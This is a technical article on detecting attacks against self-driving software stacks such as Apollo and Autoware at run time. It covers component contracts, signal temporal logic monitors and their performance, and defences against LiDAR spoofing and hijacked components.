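# Detecting Attacks on Self-Driving Software at Run Time with Input/Output Specifications

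## The driving software, its attackers and the idea of a component contract

The software that drives a self-driving car, called the driving stack, turns data from cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Many designs split the stack into a chain of components, each with its own inputs and outputs. Perception finds the objects around the car, localization works out where the car is, planning chooses a path and a speed for the next few seconds, and control turns that plan into commands.

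Anyone who can alter what passes along this chain may be able to make the car brake needlessly or fail to brake. Engineers try to prevent this with signed messages and access rights, but prevention can fail, and some attacks don't require access to the software. Another defence is to detect attacks while the car is driving. For each component, engineers write a contract that states what input the component may expect and what output it must then deliver. A separate program, called a monitor, checks the messages on board against the contract.

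Much of the public research uses two open-source stacks: Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, which the Autoware Foundation maintains. Commercial stacks are mostly secret, so the messages below come from Autoware.

### One braking decision, message by message

Autoware's components run on ROS 2, a common software layer for robots. Components publish messages on named channels called topics and subscribe to the topics they need. Suppose the car is driving at 50 km/h and a van is stopped in its lane 60 metres ahead.

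Laser pulses bounce off the van and return to the LiDAR units. Autoware merges the returns from all units into one point cloud. This message contains a long list of points in space, a time stamp, and the list's dimensions, given as height and width, but no label identifying the van.

Perception removes the points that belong to the ground and groups the rest into objects. It tracks each object from frame to frame to give it an identity and an estimated velocity, and Autoware also predicts where moving objects will go. The output is the object list. According to Autoware's *Perception*, the interface page for this component, each entry has a class with a probability, a probability that the object exists, a position, velocity and acceleration with their uncertainties, a shape, and one or more predicted paths. The van would appear as a truck or car with a speed near zero. Perception also sends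 the non-ground points to planning, which gives planning a second, cruder record of the van.

Planning combines the object list with the map, the route and the car's position. It places a stop point before the van and produces a trajectory. The trajectory is usually 10 seconds long, with a point every 0.1 seconds, according to Autoware's *Planning component design*. If the car brakes at a moderate 3 m/s², the speeds at those points fall from 13.9 m/s to zero over about 4.6 seconds and 32 metres.

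Control compares the trajectory with the car's current position and speed, and sends a target steering angle, speed and acceleration. Autoware's specification for the topic that carries these commands, */control/command/control_cmd*, sets a rate of 33 messages a second, so this stop takes about 150 commands. Many cars accept only pedal positions or brake pressure, and for these an adapter looks up the pedal value that gives the desired deceleration at the current speed. The result goes to the car over the car's own protocol, such as CAN (Controller Area Network), the wiring standard that links the electronic units of most cars. Autoware's *Vehicle interface* also lists the reports the car sends back, including its measured speed and steering angle.

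| Step | Topic and message type | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | /sensing/lidar/concatenated/pointcloud (PointCloud2) | time stamp, height, width, points |
| Object list | /perception/object_recognition/objects (PredictedObjects) | identity, class, existence probability, position, velocity, acceleration, shape, predicted paths |
| Planned trajectory | /planning/trajectory (Trajectory) | series of positions, speeds and accelerations |
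| Control command | /control/command/control_cmd (Control) | steering angle and its rate of change; speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) |
| Actuator command | /control/command/actuation_cmd (ActuationCommandStamped) | accelerator, brake and steering values |

### Where an attacker can enter

An attacker who wants the car to hit the van can target several points along this chain, and these points require quite different levels of access.

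An attacker can alter the physical scene without access to the car. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier classified it as a speed-limit sign in most of their pictures. They tested the classifier without the rest of the driving software, so the experiment did not show whether a complete car would have failed to stop.

Sensor spoofing manipulates the signal a sensor receives. Yulong Cao and colleagues showed in 2019 that carefully timed laser pulses can place false points in a LiDAR's output, and that these points can make Apollo's perception report an obstacle where the road is empty. Roberts (2025), in *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software*, brings together studies of attacks on low-level sensor data, rule-based planners and control algorithms, and asks how an attack on one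 part of the software spreads to the others.

Messages between components give attackers a third way in. The original ROS had no authentication, so any program on the network could publish on any topic. An extension called SROS added authentication and permissions, but a genuine message can still do harm if it arrives at the wrong time. Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues simulated a replay attack with recorded Apollo data in *AVGuardian* (2020). Replayed GPS messages with valid signatures could make obstacles in the car's lane appear to be outside it if the messages were at least four seconds old.

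An attacker may also take over a component and run other code in its place. Hong and colleagues consider sensor drivers the most likely target because they communicate with outside hardware and often come from third parties. They found fixes for out-of-bounds array accesses and uninitialized variables in the change history of Apollo's LiDAR, GPS, radar and CAN drivers. Attackers have used similar mistakes to compromise ordinary cars.

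Finally, an attacker can bypass the stack and forge the actuator command. In the best-known case, from 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, with the driver's consent, reached a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network and sent messages on its CAN bus that affected the brakes and steering. A person was driving the Jeep, but a self-driving car also has to send commands to its brakes in some similar form.

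### What a component may publish

Hong and colleagues examined how well permissions in Apollo and Autoware limit what a hijacked component can do, as they should. They counted 60 to 80 message types, each with up to dozens of fields. SROS grants permissions for whole messages, so a component allowed to publish a message can write every field in it, including fields it has no reason to change.

Their tool, AVGuardian, analyses the source code and traces each field from the incoming message to the outgoing one. If a component only copies a field, it does not need the right to alter it. In Apollo 5.0, a code base of about 400,000 lines, this was true of 61 of the 203 published fields. Unnecessary reading rights were even more common, since components never used 520 of the 749 fields they received. Apollo's developers confirmed the problem and explained that they had wanted a generous message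 format that outside contributors could easily build on.

Most of these excess rights are harmless. Hong and colleagues picked out nine with consequences for safety or privacy, and built two collisions from them:

- A small program in the GPS driver publishes the coordinate transform that perception uses to place obstacles on the map. It should copy the values from the GPS message. By adding an offset of up to 15 (ROS coordinates are in metres), an attacker moves the obstacle ahead into another lane.
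- A program in the LiDAR driver corrects the point cloud for the car's own motion and copies the height and width fields unchanged. If an attacker sets the height to zero, perception works with an empty point cloud and reports no obstacles.

In both cases the false messages lasted five seconds, because Apollo keeps tracking an obstacle for about that long after losing it. In Apollo's simulator, the car then drove into the obstacle. Hong and colleagues used sensor data from real roads in Sunnyvale, California, but they assumed the break-in and injected the false messages themselves. Their result therefore provides evidence about what a hijacked driver program could do, but little about how easily someone could hijack one.

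Autoware had similar gaps at the other end of the chain. A component that only passed on the vehicle command had permission to rewrite its steering, accelerator and brake fields. These findings cover versions from 2020 and earlier. Autoware has since moved to ROS 2 and new message formats, so the counts no longer apply to the current code.

In AVGuardian's remedy, the original sender signs each copied field and the final receiver verifies the signature. In a test with recorded data, this raised the average time from position estimate to control command from 110 to 118 milliseconds. The check is exact because it only tests whether a value has changed, but it applies only to copied fields. The other 142 published fields in Apollo hold values that the publisher is supposed to compute or change, so signatures don't help there. A hijacked planner is allowed to publish a trajectory, even one that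 runs through the van. To recognize that trajectory as bad, a monitor needs some specification of a good one.

### Contracts, assumptions and guarantees

Software engineers have written such statements since the 1980s, when Bertrand Meyer coined the phrase "design by contract". A contract for a component is a pair (A, G). The assumption A describes what the component's surroundings must provide, chiefly its inputs. The guarantee G describes what the component must deliver in return. A component is correct with respect to the contract if all its behaviour satisfies

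A ⇒ G,

which is the same as "either A is false, or G is true". Both parts usually concern a sequence of messages over time, since a requirement such as "within half a second" has no meaning for a single message. Temporal logic gives such requirements an exact form.

For the car and the van, three contracts might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrations.

- **Perception.** *Assumption:* the sensors deliver fresh and genuine data, and the weather is within the range for which the engineers designed the system. *Guarantee:* every vehicle on the road within 80 metres ahead appears in the object list within 0.3 seconds, at most one metre from its real position.
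- **Planning.** *Assumption:* the object list and the car's estimated position are up to date and correct within stated errors. *Guarantee:* the trajectory starts where the car is, keeps to the speed limit, stays two metres clear of every listed object and requires no harder braking than the car can manage.
- **Control.** *Assumption:* the car is physically able to follow the trajectory, and the reported speed and position are right. *Guarantee:* the commands stay within fixed limits and keep the car within half a metre of the trajectory.

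Perception's guarantee supplies a large part of planning's assumption. A monitor can check some of these contracts more fully than others. It can check the whole control contract using numbers in the messages, if the reported speed and position are trusted. Perception's guarantee concerns where vehicles actually are, which no onboard message contains, so a monitor has to look for indirect evidence.

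A violation is an observed sequence of messages that breaks an assumption (A) or a guarantee (G). If A holds and G does not, the component itself has failed, whether through an attack or an ordinary bug. If A does not hold, the formula A ⇒ G is true whatever the component does. This is reasonable for assigning fault, because nobody can expect a planner to avoid a van that is missing from its input, but it is a poor rule for raising alarms. If an attacker corrupted the inputs, every later component would satisfy the formula, and a monitor that tested only the formula would raise no alarm while the car drove into the van. A monitor therefore has to check A and G separately and report which of them failed.

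Attacks through the entry points described earlier affect these assumptions and guarantees differently. False laser returns break perception's assumption, even though perception's code runs as written. A hijacked planner breaks planning's guarantee. A forged brake command on the CAN bus leaves the messages of all three components looking normal, so the attack is detectable only from the car's departure from the trajectory.

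Where a contract monitor runs matters as much as the rules it checks. Hong and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls a component can also disable any defence inside it, and they put their checks in the message layer between components. A contract monitor must also run outside the components it checks.

Autoware already contains simple monitors. One measures the rate of control commands, which is specified as 33 a second. Autoware sets it to give a warning below 5 a second, and an error below 1 a second or after a full second without a command, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. Control can therefore slow to a sixth of its specified rate without a warning. That tolerance may be sensible for faults on a busy computer, but the monitor checks only timing, so it passes wrong commands that arrive on time. Other parts of Autoware check content. Its *Control component design*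 describes a gate that limits abnormal values, such as a sudden change of steering, and a validator checks each trajectory before control receives it.

### How run-time checking differs from proof, testing and learned models

A monitor checks only the drive it observes, so it cannot show that a component is correct in general, and it can report a violation only once the violation has begun. But it works without any information about the component's internals, which has become more useful as learned components enter the stack. For example, Autoware 2.0 lets users replace the rule-based planner with a neural network, and the validator runs as before because the output message stays the same.

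A proof before deployment covers every behaviour, including those that no test drive would reach, but engineers can usually carry it out only for a simplified model. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) used a proof assistant to show that an abstract vehicle stays close to its path and can reach its next target point at the right speed. The proof applies to Autoware's real controller only while certain conditions hold, for instance that the acceleration stays within set bounds and that enough distance remains to change speed. Ishii therefore recorded simulated drives and checked the conditions at each step.

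With a tolerance of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the conditions held and the car reached its target in 84% of the recorded stretches in a simple simulator and 77% in a more detailed one. The car never missed the target when the conditions held. Most of the other stretches failed the conditions from the start or at a later step, and in about 1% of all stretches the car broke a condition but still reached the target. Ishii ran these checks afterwards on stored logs and simulated no attacks, so the figures show how well a model fits a working controller and don't measure attack detection.

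Against an attacker, a proof has a further limit. It concerns the code that the developers wrote, and a hijacked component runs something else.

Testing has the same limit, because a test covers only the scenarios someone thought of and ends before the car goes on the road. Engineers run the stack through chosen scenarios, often in a simulator, where they know the true position of every object and can tell with certainty whether perception was right. They can also inject attacks, and much of the evidence on run-time monitors comes from such tests. The same contract can serve as the pass criterion in a test and later as the rule a monitor checks.

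The remaining alternative is to learn what normal driving looks like from recorded data and raise an alarm when the car departs from it. Nobody has to write any rules, and such a detector may pick up an attack that no contract covers. It may also raise a false alarm at a rare but harmless event, such as an emergency stop for a child, because the training data contained few such events. An alarm that says "this is unusual" also gives an engineer less information than one that says "the trajectory passes within two metres of object 14". Some methods fall between learned detectors and hand-written contracts. ADAssure, which Roberts helped to develop, mines rules from records of the vehicle's motion, and these are reviewed before they serve as assertions for debugging the controller.

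## How a written contract becomes a running check

Before a monitor can check a contract, engineers must express it in quantities that a program can compute from messages. For example, a rule might require the car to brake within 0.3 seconds if the gap to the vehicle ahead is at most v²/(2·4.6) + 1 metres. The first term is the distance a car at speed v needs to stop when it brakes at 4.6 m/s², roughly half of what good tyres allow on a dry road, and the extra metre is a margin. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the limit is about 25.5 metres.

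The rule is a guarantee for planning and control together. Their inputs are the object list and the car's speed, and their output is the control command. The guarantee assumes that both inputs are correct and recent.

### From messages to numbers

The engineer first chooses which messages the monitor reads. Here the object list, the car's speed report and the control command are enough. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes an open-source library that builds monitors from formulas and can run as a ROS program. The engineer notes beside each variable which topic it comes from, and the monitor subscribes to those topics.

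The messages do not arrive together. Object lists might come ten times a second, about a third as often as control commands. RTAMT's ROS monitor stores the latest message from each topic and reads all of them at a fixed rate. This is simple, but when the car is travelling at 15 m/s, an object list that is 0.1 seconds old overstates the distance to a stopped van by 1.5 metres, which is more than the rule's whole margin. The monitor can correct for this by subtracting the distance the car has covered since the list's time stamp.

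The check also needs a limit on the age of messages. Without one, a monitor that stores the latest message will keep evaluating it after new messages stop arriving on the topic. An age limit also helps against replay attacks if the time stamp is genuine. A hijacked component can write any time stamp, so the monitor should compare the stamp with its own clock.

Next the monitor computes the quantities in the rule. For the gap, it picks out the objects in the car's lane and measures the distance to the nearest one. If the lane is empty, it must substitute a large value, such as 100 metres. "Brake" also needs a numerical definition, and in this example the car counts as braking if the control command requests a deceleration b of at least 3 m/s². Ordinary program code computes these values, and if that code has a mistake, the monitor can evaluate the rule correctly but use the wrong number.

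### The rule as a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about signals, that is, quantities that change over time. It adds time limits to comparisons such as "b is at least 3". The two operators that contracts use most are "always", for something that must hold throughout a period, and "eventually", for something that must happen at least once within it. In STL the example reads

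always (gap ≤ v²/9.2 + 1 → eventually[0, 0.3] b ≥ 3).

The brackets give the period in seconds, counted from the moment being checked, and the arrow means "if … then". An "always" without brackets covers the whole drive.

A formula either holds or fails, but a monitor can also compute by how much. This number is the robustness value, written ρ, and it follows from the parts of the formula:

| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
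|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x(t) − c |
| x ≤ c | c − x(t) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ → ψ | the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a, b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, s) for s between t + a and t + b |
| eventually[a, b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, s) for s between t + a and t + b |

A positive value means the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative value means it violates the formula. Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate this with the requirement that a signal always stay at or below 1.1. A signal that peaks just under the limit scores +0.048, and one that overshoots it scores −0.198. There are other definitions of robustness, but *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this one as the most common in testing and monitoring. The paper treats a value of exactly zero as inconclusive, whereas some tools count it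 as satisfied.

Engineers can nest the operators. In a simulated service robot, Yamaguchi and colleagues required the controller's tracking error to satisfy `always[0, 7] eventually[0, 5] (error < 0.1)`. From every moment in a seven-second period, the error must fall below 0.1 at least once in the following five seconds. The check therefore fails only if the error stays at 0.1 or above for five seconds straight, starting within that period.

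Suppose the car is doing 15 m/s, a lorry ahead turns off, and a stopped van appears in the object list at 22 metres. The gap is 3.5 metres below the limit, so the "if" part holds with a value of 3.5, and its negation has the value −3.5. If the car does not brake, b stays at zero and the braking part has the value 0 − 3 = −3. The larger of −3.5 and −3 is −3, so the car violates the rule.

That calculation compares metres with metres per second squared, and the result can mislead. Had the van appeared at 25 metres, the value would have been −0.5, although the car braked just as little. The value reflects the smallest change that would satisfy the formula, which here is moving the van half a metre. Yamaguchi and colleagues avoid this with a variant of STL that marks each variable as an input or an output. Its "output robustness" holds the inputs fixed and gives −3 in both cases. If the van is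 40 metres away, the rule does not require the car to brake, and the output robustness is infinite. An engineer can then tell whether the components passed because they braked or because they never had to.

### Violated, satisfied or not yet decided

When the van appears, the car has not braked, but it still has 0.3 seconds to do so. It is too early to call the contract satisfied, and calling it violated would raise a false alarm every time a car met an obstacle, even if the car then braked in time. A monitor therefore needs a third verdict, "not yet decided". *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a monitor's verdict as a question mark until the observations so far settle it as true or false.

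Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, put numbers on the undecided state. Their monitor computes the lowest and the highest robustness value that any continuation of the drive could still produce. If the whole range lies below zero, the car has violated the rule whatever it does next. If the range lies above zero, the car has satisfied it. Suppose the control command can request between 0 and 8 m/s². The braking part can then reach at most 8 − 3 = 5, and without any braking the example runs as follows:

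| Time since the van appeared | Gap | Possible robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 22.0 m | −3 to 5 | not yet decided |
| 0.1 s | 20.5 m | −3 to 5 | not yet decided |
| 0.2 s | 19.0 m | −3 to 5 | not yet decided |
| 0.3 s | 17.5 m | −3 | violated |

By the time of the violation, the car would need to brake at 6.4 m/s² to stop before the van, which is hard but possible on a dry road. If control instead requests 4 m/s² at 0.2 seconds, the range becomes 1 to 5 and the monitor can immediately report that the car has met this deadline.

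A single braking command satisfies the rule, even if the next command, 30 milliseconds later, releases the brake. An engineer could close this loophole by requiring the car to start braking within 0.3 seconds and keep braking for one second: eventually[0, 0.3] always[0, 1] b ≥ 3. With this longer rule, the detection delay starts to depend on how the rule is evaluated.

To evaluate a formula about the future at a given moment, RTAMT waits for the sum of the formula's time limits, here 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 seconds. A car that never brakes has broken the longer rule after 0.3 seconds, and the method of Deshmukh and colleagues would report the violation then. RTAMT reports it after 1.3 seconds, when the van is 2.5 metres away. Splitting the requirement into two rules, one for the start of braking and one for its duration, avoids the extra second.

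When an "always" covers the whole drive, the monitor can never report it as satisfied before the drive ends, and after the first violation the verdict stays "violated" for the rest of the drive. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that must keep its speed below 10 for 100 time units. It exceeds the limit from time 20 to 35 and again from 40 to 45, but a conventional monitor does not register that the first episode has ended or that a second has occurred. On a car, a harmless glitch in the second minute could mask an attack in the fortieth. Some monitors reset themselves after each violation. Zhang and colleagues instead compute whether each instant contributes to a violation, which separates the episodes and took little extra time in their experiments. For the braking rule, it is enough to drop the outer "always"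 and report a separate verdict for each moment at which the gap is too small.

### When the input itself is false

Suppose an attacker changes the object list so that the van appears in the next lane, as Hong and colleagues did in one of their simulated collisions. The car's own lane now appears empty, so the gap takes its substitute value of 100 metres. The robustness value rises from −3 to about 74.5, which means the rule holds by a wider margin than it would in ordinary traffic.

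The assumption A is now false, so the contract A ⇒ G holds whatever the car does. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) adds a second requirement that the monitor raise an alarm if A is false. In this scheme, engineers prove the guarantee before deployment and monitor only the assumption, because nobody knows the component's surroundings in advance. Such a proof does not cover a hijacked component, so a monitor for attacks has to check the guarantee as well.

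Parts of the example's assumption are easy to check. The monitor can check how old the object list is, whether speed reports arrive at their normal rate, and whether the reported speed agrees with the distance the car has covered. All of these checks can pass even when the van's listed position is wrong.

An assumption can also fail when every component fulfils its own contract. Watanabe, Kang and colleagues at a Toyota research company simulated two driver-assistance features in *Runtime Monitoring for Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* (2018). The first holds the brakes when another car is about to hit a stationary vehicle from behind, and releases them if the driver presses the accelerator to escape. It assumes that the engine will then respond to the pedal. The second feature, which the driver downloads later, cuts engine power after an abrupt press of the accelerator, in case the press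 was a mistake. When the driver tries to escape, the second feature cuts the power as its contract guarantees, which breaks the first feature's assumption. An STL monitor on that assumption detected the conflict. The simulation involved no attacker, but a malicious download that interfered with the engine in the same way would break the same assumption.

Sokolsky and colleagues also warn that the monitor and the component may not be working from the same input. They place their monitor in the component's own code, where it receives values only after an input library has processed them. Their example is a small program that adds up distances from GPS points. Each line of input holds a time, a latitude and a longitude, and the authors compare two correct ways of reading it:

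- One version reads number by number and ignores line breaks. If a new sensor adds the altitude to each line, the program takes the altitude for the next time stamp. The values soon break the limits in the assumption, and the monitor raises a stream of alarms.
- The other version reads a whole line and takes the first three numbers. The extra altitude does no harm. But if the line breaks disappear, the program reads the entire file as one line, uses only the first point and computes a wrong distance. The single point it read is within all limits, so there is no alarm.

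The monitor used the same rules in both versions, and only the library calls differed. One remedy Sokolsky and colleagues suggest is to strengthen the assumptions, for example by requiring a final field with the number of points in the file. Another is to put the monitor in the library, where it has access to the unprocessed input.

A monitor that runs outside the component decodes the messages itself, so its values may differ from the ones the component uses. For example, the component may drop messages when its queue is full, or convert positions with a coordinate transform that the monitor never read. Engineers could find accidental differences if the component published the values it used, but a hijacked component could publish false values that would pass the monitor's checks.

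### Where the contracts come from

Engineers wrote most of the contracts described so far by hand, which takes knowledge of the component and a decision about every constant. The constants matter a great deal. In *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA*, Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros connected RTAMT to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and monitored an experimental cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Their safe-distance rule assumes that the car may brake at only 2.9 m/s². At 15 m/s with a stopped obstacle ahead, the rule gives about 41 metres, compared with 25.5 metres in the example above.

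The safe-distance rule proved useful. With one set of controller settings, the simulated car broke it for more than 15 seconds while waiting at a traffic light. With another set, the car broke it only slightly and recovered quickly. But the car also broke a second rule, which limited the speed difference between it and the car in front, during normal driving. When the car in front pulled away from a stop sign or a green light, the one behind took a moment to follow. This broke the rule even though it had an exception for stops. Zapridou and colleagues did not regard these violations as faults in the cruise control, and an attack monitor using this rule would have raised false alarms.

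Some components are hard to describe by hand. STL works well when a few numbers, such as speed and distance, describe the system. Learned perception represents a scene internally without such simple variables, and *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls writing formal specifications over this representation an open challenge. The paper proposes formulas whose basic statements refer to the internal representation.

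Engineers can instead mine contracts from recorded drives. In the simplest case, an engineer supplies the form of the rule and a program fits the numbers. For the braking rule, the program would search for the shortest deadline that every recorded drive meets. Other methods construct the formula as well. *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic* (2023) does this for a logic closely related to STL and looks for formulas that a monitor can check efficiently. Mining saves effort when a stack has hundreds of message fields, and it may find patterns that no engineer thought to write down.

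A mined rule describes what the car did, which may differ from what it should do. If a slow planner made the recorded stack always take 0.6 seconds to brake, the mined deadline is 0.6 seconds, even if the car should brake sooner. An attacker who can influence the recordings can lengthen the deadline further. A single drive in which the car took 1.2 seconds to brake raises it to 1.2 seconds, and in that time a car at 15 m/s covers 18 of the 22 metres in the example. The program could discard the most extreme drives, but then it may also discard real emergencies and later raise false alarms when they recur. Mined rules also don't cover situations missing from the recordings, whereas an engineer can write a rule for an event that has never happened.

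These arguments from how mining works favour having engineers decide the form of a rule, using data to suggest the constants, and having someone review the result, as with ADAssure. Language models may take over some of the drafting. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses them to draft STL formulas for test scenarios. A drafted formula needs the same review, because it can be evaluated even if its time limit is wrong.

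### Speed and memory

Evaluating a formula mostly means finding the smallest or largest value in a moving time window. Searching the whole window at every step is slow when the window is long, so monitors keep a short list of candidates. To track the minimum, the monitor deletes every stored value larger than the newest one, because those values will leave the window first and can never be the minimum again. It then deletes values that have left the window, and the first remaining entry is the minimum. Each value enters and leaves the list once, so the average work per step does not grow with the window. For the braking rule, the monitor needs to store about ten control commands.

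Deshmukh and colleagues used this technique in simulations of car components and measured an overhead below 1%. In most of their experiments they saved 10 to 20% of the simulation time, because they could stop a run as soon as the verdict was certain.

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured RTAMT's speed on a fast desktop computer. The slowest configuration, a Python version that accepts values at irregular times, took about 0.5 milliseconds per sample. At 33 samples a second, checking one formula this way would use under 2% of a processor core. For monitoring during operation, the C++ version ran about ten times as fast as the Python one. They did not report memory use.

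*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents a newer tool, written in Rust, and compares it with RTAMT on a server. The times below are for signals of 100,000 samples, and the memory figures are the increase in memory use during the run. p and q stand for simple conditions.

| Formula | RTAMT time | SENTIL time | RTAMT memory | SENTIL memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always[0, 50] x > 10 | 280 ms | 8.1 ms | 6.8 MB | 0.5 MB |
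| p → eventually[0, 20] q | 729 ms | 16.4 ms | 2.1 MB | 0.4 MB |
| always[0, 200] (p and eventually[5, 15] q) | 941 ms | 17.1 ms | 0.5 MB | 0.0 MB |

SENTIL was 35 to 63 times as fast as RTAMT across all five formulas in this test, although the figure in the accompanying text is 14 to 31 times. RTAMT's memory use falls as the formulas grow more complex, which suggests that the memory figures depend more on the order of the tests than on what each formula needs. Quansah and Bonnah write that RTAMT stores the whole signal, so its memory use grows without limit, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues write that their fixed-rate monitors have an upper bound on resources. Even the slowest result in the table is under 0.01 milliseconds per sample, so for simple rules both tools are far faster than a driving stack requires.

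SENTIL's distinctive feature is that it also handles probabilities, as in "the chance of ten seconds without a collision must be at least 99%". For each sensor reading, it uses a model of the sensor's noise to generate many slightly different versions, then counts how many satisfy the formula. This takes much more computation. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples, according to a standard bound that Quansah and Bonnah cite.

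SENTIL ran with Apollo in CARLA on a simulated drive of 15 minutes and 8.2 kilometres, with data arriving 500 times a second. The monitor checked three properties: the car stays within 0.3 metres of its intended line, it keeps more than 5 metres from obstacles, and it meets the 99% requirement just mentioned. Updates typically took 0.64 milliseconds to process, and 99% took no more than 1.83, within the 2 milliseconds available. After 347 seconds, at a crowded junction, the estimated probability fell to 94% because the pedestrians' movements were uncertain, although the car was still within 0.3 metres of its line. The car slowed, and the estimate recovered within 1.8 seconds.

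The trial showed that the monitor can keep up with Apollo in a simulator. It included no attacks, so it did not test attack detection, and Quansah and Bonnah do not report how many alarms were false. All three properties concern the vehicle as a whole, so a violation would not have shown which component was at fault. The noise model also limits SENTIL's use against sensor spoofing. Engineers fit it to earlier recordings with known true values, so it describes a sensor's ordinary errors. If an attacker shifts a reading by ten metres, SENTIL generates its variations around the false position and may report a high probability of safety.

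The comparison with RTAMT in this trial is also doubtful. Quansah and Bonnah state that RTAMT took 47 milliseconds per update on the same data, several thousand times as long as in their own benchmark, and do not explain the difference. They also give the same figure for a Raspberry Pi 4, a much weaker computer.

Quansah and Bonnah ran SENTIL on that small computer in a real self-driving vehicle for two hours and 87 kilometres. It evaluated 60 formulas 85 times a second and used 12.3 megabytes of memory. The longest update took 11.09 milliseconds, so every update met the 11.76-millisecond deadline, but there was room for only a few more formulas. The monitor reported 23 violations, about one every five minutes. Three were drops in the estimated probability of avoiding a collision in dense merging traffic. Quansah and Bonnah do not say how many of the 23 reflected real danger.

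## Checking perception and localization without knowing the truth

The natural contract for perception and localization is a limit on error:

|reported position − real position| ≤ ε.

Only a simulator can supply the second term. If a car had a sensor that always gave true positions, perception and localization would already use it.

A monitor can instead check properties that true positions have and false ones may lack. For example, a van's position cannot jump suddenly, and two sensors pointed at the van should both detect it. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, takes this approach for autonomous aircraft. It treats a neural network as a black box and compares the network's output with data from sensors that engineers have already shown to be reliable. All such checks are weaker than the original contract because they can accept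 a wrong position or reject a right one.

| Check | Inputs | Rule | Output | What can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of one object | successive object lists | the speed between frames stays below a limit | pass or fail for each object | a slow false drift |
| Laser light and solid objects | point cloud, object list | few laser beams pass through a listed vehicle | box kept or rejected | a real vehicle missing from the list |
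| Class and movement | class, series of boxes | the boxes move as that class usually does | match or mismatch | a car in the wrong place that is still listed as a car |
| Agreement between sensors | separate lists from camera, LiDAR and radar | sensors with a shared view report the same objects | pass or fail for each comparison | the same error in every list |
| Position and lane markings | estimated position, map, camera image | both sources give a similar distance from the lane centre | accumulated difference | an error along the road |

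### One object over time

Suppose the car is waiting at a junction and perception sends ten object lists a second. One list puts a van at 30 metres, and the next puts the same van at 24 metres. The van would have to travel at 60 m/s to cover 6 metres in 0.1 seconds, which exceeds a limit of 50 m/s (180 km/h). The monitor needs only the van's identity, its two positions and their timestamps, and it can raise an alarm on the first false frame.

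If an attacker instead moves the van's listed position by 0.3 metres a frame, the implied speed is 3 m/s. That is normal for a vehicle pulling away, so the rule holds in every frame. After two seconds the position is off by 6 metres, the same error as in the first case.

A limit on acceleration makes this attack harder, because going from standstill to 3 m/s within one frame implies 30 m/s², roughly three times what good tyres allow. But the attacker can build up the drift over a full second, at a believable 3 m/s². Measurement errors also make the limit harder to apply. If each position may be wrong by 0.1 metres in either direction, a speed computed from two frames can be wrong by 2 m/s, and an acceleration computed from three frames by 40 m/s². The monitor has to average over more frames before it can use such a limit, which delays detection further.

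Once the car is moving, the limit must apply to an object's speed over the ground, because two cars each driving at 30 m/s toward each other normally close the gap at 60 m/s. The monitor needs the car's own position and speed to compute speed over the ground, so a localization error can make every object seem to move at the same time.

The rule also depends on the tracker, the part of perception that gives objects their identities. If the tracker gives the van at 24 metres a new identity, the monitor has no pair of positions to compare. In its data, one van has vanished and another has appeared, so the contract needs rules for those events too. *PerceMon* (2021) describes a monitor for rules of this kind, which ran with a camera-based detector and a tracker in the CARLA simulator. One of its rules requires an object's box in the camera image to overlap by more than 30% with its box in the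 previous frame. Detectors often miss a real object for several frames, as *PerceMon* notes, so a strict rule against disappearance would raise false alarms.

Some attacks delay the object list by making the detector report so many false objects that the tracker cannot process them in the 33 to 100 milliseconds it commonly has per frame. *TrackShield* (2026) counters this by limiting how many new objects the tracker may start to follow, deleting recent or poorly matched ones, and capping the number of detections it tries to match. These limits sit inside the tracker, so they would not stop an attacker who had taken it over. A monitor outside the tracker can at least detect the delay if it enforces a limit on message age.

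### Vehicles that let laser light through

A real car blocks laser light, so LiDAR beams should end at its surface, and the monitor should find little open space inside the car's bounding box. Because a spoofer can add only a limited number of false points, many beams pass through the false car's location and hit the road or a building behind it.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses this fact in a defence called CARLO. CARLO reads the point cloud and the boxes perception found, and rejects boxes with too much free space. The test needs only one point cloud, so CARLO does not have to wait for later frames.

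The paper tested CARLO on Apollo 5.0 with Adv-LiDAR, a program that computes where to place false points so that perception reports a vehicle. CARLO reduced the success rate of these attacks from more than 95% to less than 5%. Adv-LiDAR tended to place the points slightly too high, which separated them from the rest of the scene and made them easier to detect.

The paper then tested CARLO against an attack designed with knowledge of how it works. An attacker can do little about the free space, because the real beams still pass through it, so the attack used points chosen to produce a false vehicle with the smallest possible box. This attack also failed. However, the designers of the defence computed these attacks in software, and an attack by someone else might do better.

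CARLO's rule applies only to boxes that perception has reported, so if an attacker removes a real van from the point cloud, there is no box to test. The rule also does little against an attacker who slightly shifts the box of a real car, because the car still blocks the light.

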